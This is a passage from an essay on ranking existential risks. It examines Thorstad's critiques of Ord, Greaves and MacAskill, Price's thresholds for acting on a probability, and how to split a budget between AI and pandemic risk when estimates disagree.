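AI safety work comes out about 5,500 times as cost-effective as the pandemic programme, but the difference in risk explains only a factor of 22. The other factor, 250, comes from the assumption that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the danger from AI. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for cost-effectiveness here. They also regard neglectedness as crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they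 were unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent heavily on the best long-term projects. The $250 billion they assume for the pandemic programme is a deliberately high estimate for a general improvement in health care, so a programme aimed at the deadliest pandemics might be much more cost-effective.

Spending can also make a risk worse. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, points out that technology that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, and that Ord himself thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea. An estimate of the impact rate can't show whether developing the technology would add to the danger in this way.

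### How continuing danger lowers the value of survival

These calculations assume that humanity will have a very long future once it has escaped a danger. Thorstad argues that people who believe the present risk is high have little justification for assuming this.

*High risk, low reward* starts from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. People who survive the present century can then expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. At a risk of 20 per cent that is five centuries, and at 2 per cent it is fifty. Halving a 20 per cent risk for this century raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of five centuries is half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk raises it by 1 percentage point, and a hundredth of fifty centuries is also half a century. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk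 is worth

$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

A higher risk adds nothing to the value of halving it, because the risk cancels out, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. If a programme instead removes a fixed amount of risk, say one percentage point, it is worth less when the risk is higher. The gain is a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent and half a century when it is 2 per cent.

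The model is crude because later centuries may hold many more people, so Thorstad also lets a century's value grow with the square of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20 per cent.

His second argument, in *Three mistakes*, concerns the difference between the risk in one period and the risk accumulated over many. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. This treats the cut as an extra 1 in 100 million chance of getting the whole billion years. To have even that chance of lasting 10 million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about 1.8 in a million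 in every one of them. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million.)

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century and someone removes all of it for this century only. Under Bostrom's method, the gain is a fifth of 10¹⁶ lives, or 2,000 trillion. In Ord's model, the gain is one century of a billion lives, which is 2 million times smaller.

Thorstad finds a related mistake in a well-known cost estimate for biosecurity, which leaves out the background risk from everything else. Suppose biological catastrophes have a probability of 1 in 20,000 a century, and spending $250 billion cuts that by 1 per cent, or 1 in 2 million. If survivors can expect 10,000 more centuries with 10 billion people alive, 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake and the programme costs $50 per year of life saved. But if the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent a century, and the programme reduces risk only in this century, survivors can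 expect just five centuries and the cost rises to $100,000. At a total risk of 1 per cent it is $5,000, still far above the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad assumes for the best global health charities.

Both arguments depend on the danger continuing. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before people learn to manage their new technologies. *High risk, low reward* works out what follows if this is true. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

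| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

A person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a great deal to survive. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might reasonably prefer to enjoy the time left.

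Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to justify such a large fall in risk. He calculates that even a world government would give a country with 5 per cent of the world's people only about 20 times as much reason to care about global risks. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from further consumption as they grow richer and so spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks in Ord's table come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although each country has a reason to let the others pay for global safety.

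These are good reasons for doubt, but doubt alone doesn't establish his conclusion. Suppose someone sees a 1 in 10 chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent for ever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries on average, 160 times its value if the danger never ends. Nearly all of that average comes from the more hopeful possibility, which also has less evidence behind it, so a sceptic can fairly ask why its chance should be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

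Thorstad's arguments leave the order of the extinction risks mostly intact. In Ord's model, removing a percentage point of risk this century is worth the same whether the risk comes from AI, a pandemic or an asteroid. The arguments do change how all such work compares with providing bed nets, or with preventing disasters that most people would survive. Thorstad adds that falling birth rates could leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, far fewer than the 10¹⁴ of the restricted estimate. The loss of future lives from a large war or famine might then be as much as a tenth or a hundredth of the loss from extinction. A government that accepted this would have to give more weight to rankings of lesser catastrophes, in which the superforecasters put nuclear weapons above AI.

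The order could change if preventing one catastrophe also made later centuries safer. Some people think well-designed advanced AI would end the dangerous period, for example by giving a single authority the means to manage every other risk. Work on AI would then be worth more than we would estimate from AI's share of this century's risk alone. Thorstad leaves this argument aside as too difficult to settle in one paper.

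### When a probability is high enough to act on

Some decisions don't require comparing risks at all. Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" sums up his view that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. One can work out how low the bar is for a particular measure. If the measure costs *C* and removes a share *f* of a risk whose loss is *L*, it pays for itself when the probability exceeds

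$$p^* = \frac{C}{f \times L}$$

Suppose a country of 300 million people values each life at $9 million and could spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from AI. The programme is worth funding if the risk exceeds about 0.037 per cent, counting only citizens alive today and not discounting later deaths. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the experts' 3 per cent and Ord's 10 per cent are all well above that, so their disagreement does not affect this decision. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future.

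But if the programme removes only 0.1 per cent of the risk, the threshold rises to 0.37 per cent. The superforecasters' median is just above that, but the figure of 0.088 per cent from those with the best reciprocal scores is below it. The country needs some idea of whether the programme works, though it still doesn't need to know whether AI is more dangerous than pandemics.

Price compares setting the bar for action to the way hospitals and courts handle mistakes. An emergency department admits many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He uses the comparison against people who dismiss warnings about AI, but the court example also counts against acting too readily, because a false alarm can be harmful when a government responds with a ban. Those who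 question the legitimacy of bans based on disputed estimates would set the bar higher for that reason.

A well-known objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts. In the same way, someone could block any project by claiming that it has a tiny chance of destroying the world. Price agrees that this worry is reasonable and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He thinks the objection has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

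That answer works for the risk as a whole but less well for any single measure against it. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Their asteroid survey had about a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing extinction. Someone who refuses on principle to act on tiny probabilities would have to reject the survey, unless preventing smaller disasters was enough to justify it. An important difference from the mugger's offer is that astronomers measured the impact rate, while the mugger made up his reward. But the chance that a warning would save humanity is largely a guess.

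### Choosing when the estimates disagree

Suppose an official can spend a budget on reducing the existential risk from AI or from pandemics, or split it between the two. Spending all the money on one risk would remove 2 per cent of that risk, and spending half would remove 1 per cent. A sceptical adviser puts the risk from AI at 0.1 per cent and the risk from pandemics at 1 per cent. A more worried adviser puts them at 10 per cent and 3 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each plan removes.

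| Plan | If the sceptical adviser is right | If the worried adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on AI | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Everything on pandemics | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Half on each | 0.011 | 0.13 |

Dividing the money is never the best plan, but it achieves more than half of what the best plan would, whichever adviser is right. If the sceptic is right, spending everything on AI achieves only a tenth of what the best plan would. If returns diminish, the first half of the money would do more than the second, so dividing it would compare even better with the best plan.

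Another way to cope with disputed estimates is to choose measures that work against several dangers. *A critique of The Precipice* favours resilience, which includes secure supplies of food, water and medicine and stores of the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild. Stored food would help people through the darkness after a nuclear war, a super-eruption or an asteroid impact, so a government considering such stores needs only a rough idea of the combined probability. But food stores would do little against an AI system that set out to kill the survivors, and AI is the largest risk in Ord's table. The essay therefore goes too far in claiming that resilience outperforms every other approach when the future is unpredictable.

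The official could also pay for research before choosing. If each adviser is equally likely to be right, spending everything on AI removes 0.101 percentage points of risk on average, more than either alternative. Research that revealed for certain which adviser was right would let the official switch to pandemics in the sceptic's case, raising the average to 0.11. Such research is therefore worth at most about 8 per cent of the budget. It isn't worth more, even though the advisers differ by a factor of 100 about AI, because both risks are fairly small if the sceptic is right, so the official loses little by choosing the wrong one.

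The answer changes if nobody knows whether the spending on AI works. Suppose it is equally likely to remove 2 per cent of the risk or to achieve nothing. Finding out which is true would be worth up to 28 per cent of the budget, compared with 16 per cent for finding out which adviser is right about the probabilities. Under these assumptions, a study of whether safety methods work would be a better use of money than another survey about the size of the danger.

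Research seldom settles a question completely. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of its best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap between sceptical and concerned participants. Research has no practical value if every likely answer would lead to the same choice. Asteroid surveys were unusually good in both respects, because a few nights of observation can nearly settle whether an object will hit, and a positive answer would give governments reason to prepare.

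Greaves and MacAskill argue that the option of funding research strengthens their case. Even if nothing people can do today would help the far future much, researchers might discover something that would. They acknowledge that this depends on later governments and donors acting on the results.

### Which decisions a rough ranking can inform

A rough ranking is most useful early on, when nobody has costed any programmes. A foundation deciding which risks to ask researchers about first has little evidence on tractability, which is the situation Ord's rule describes. It could reasonably begin with AI and engineered pandemics before stellar explosions. A government can likewise use rough estimates to decide which hazards need an office to monitor them, because many of the estimates are far above any sensible threshold for monitoring. Neither decision depends on whether AI is three times or thirty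 times as dangerous as disease.

An official dividing a fixed budget between AI and pandemics needs to know what the money would achieve in each field, since in Greaves and MacAskill's example that accounts for far more of the difference than the probabilities do. A space agency deciding whether to spend another $1.2 billion on finding asteroids also needs to know what the money would achieve. A legislature considering limits on AI development has to weigh what the limits would achieve against the burdens they would impose. The problem is hardest for a donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets, who has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the effect of the donation, and how long humanity would last if it survived this century.
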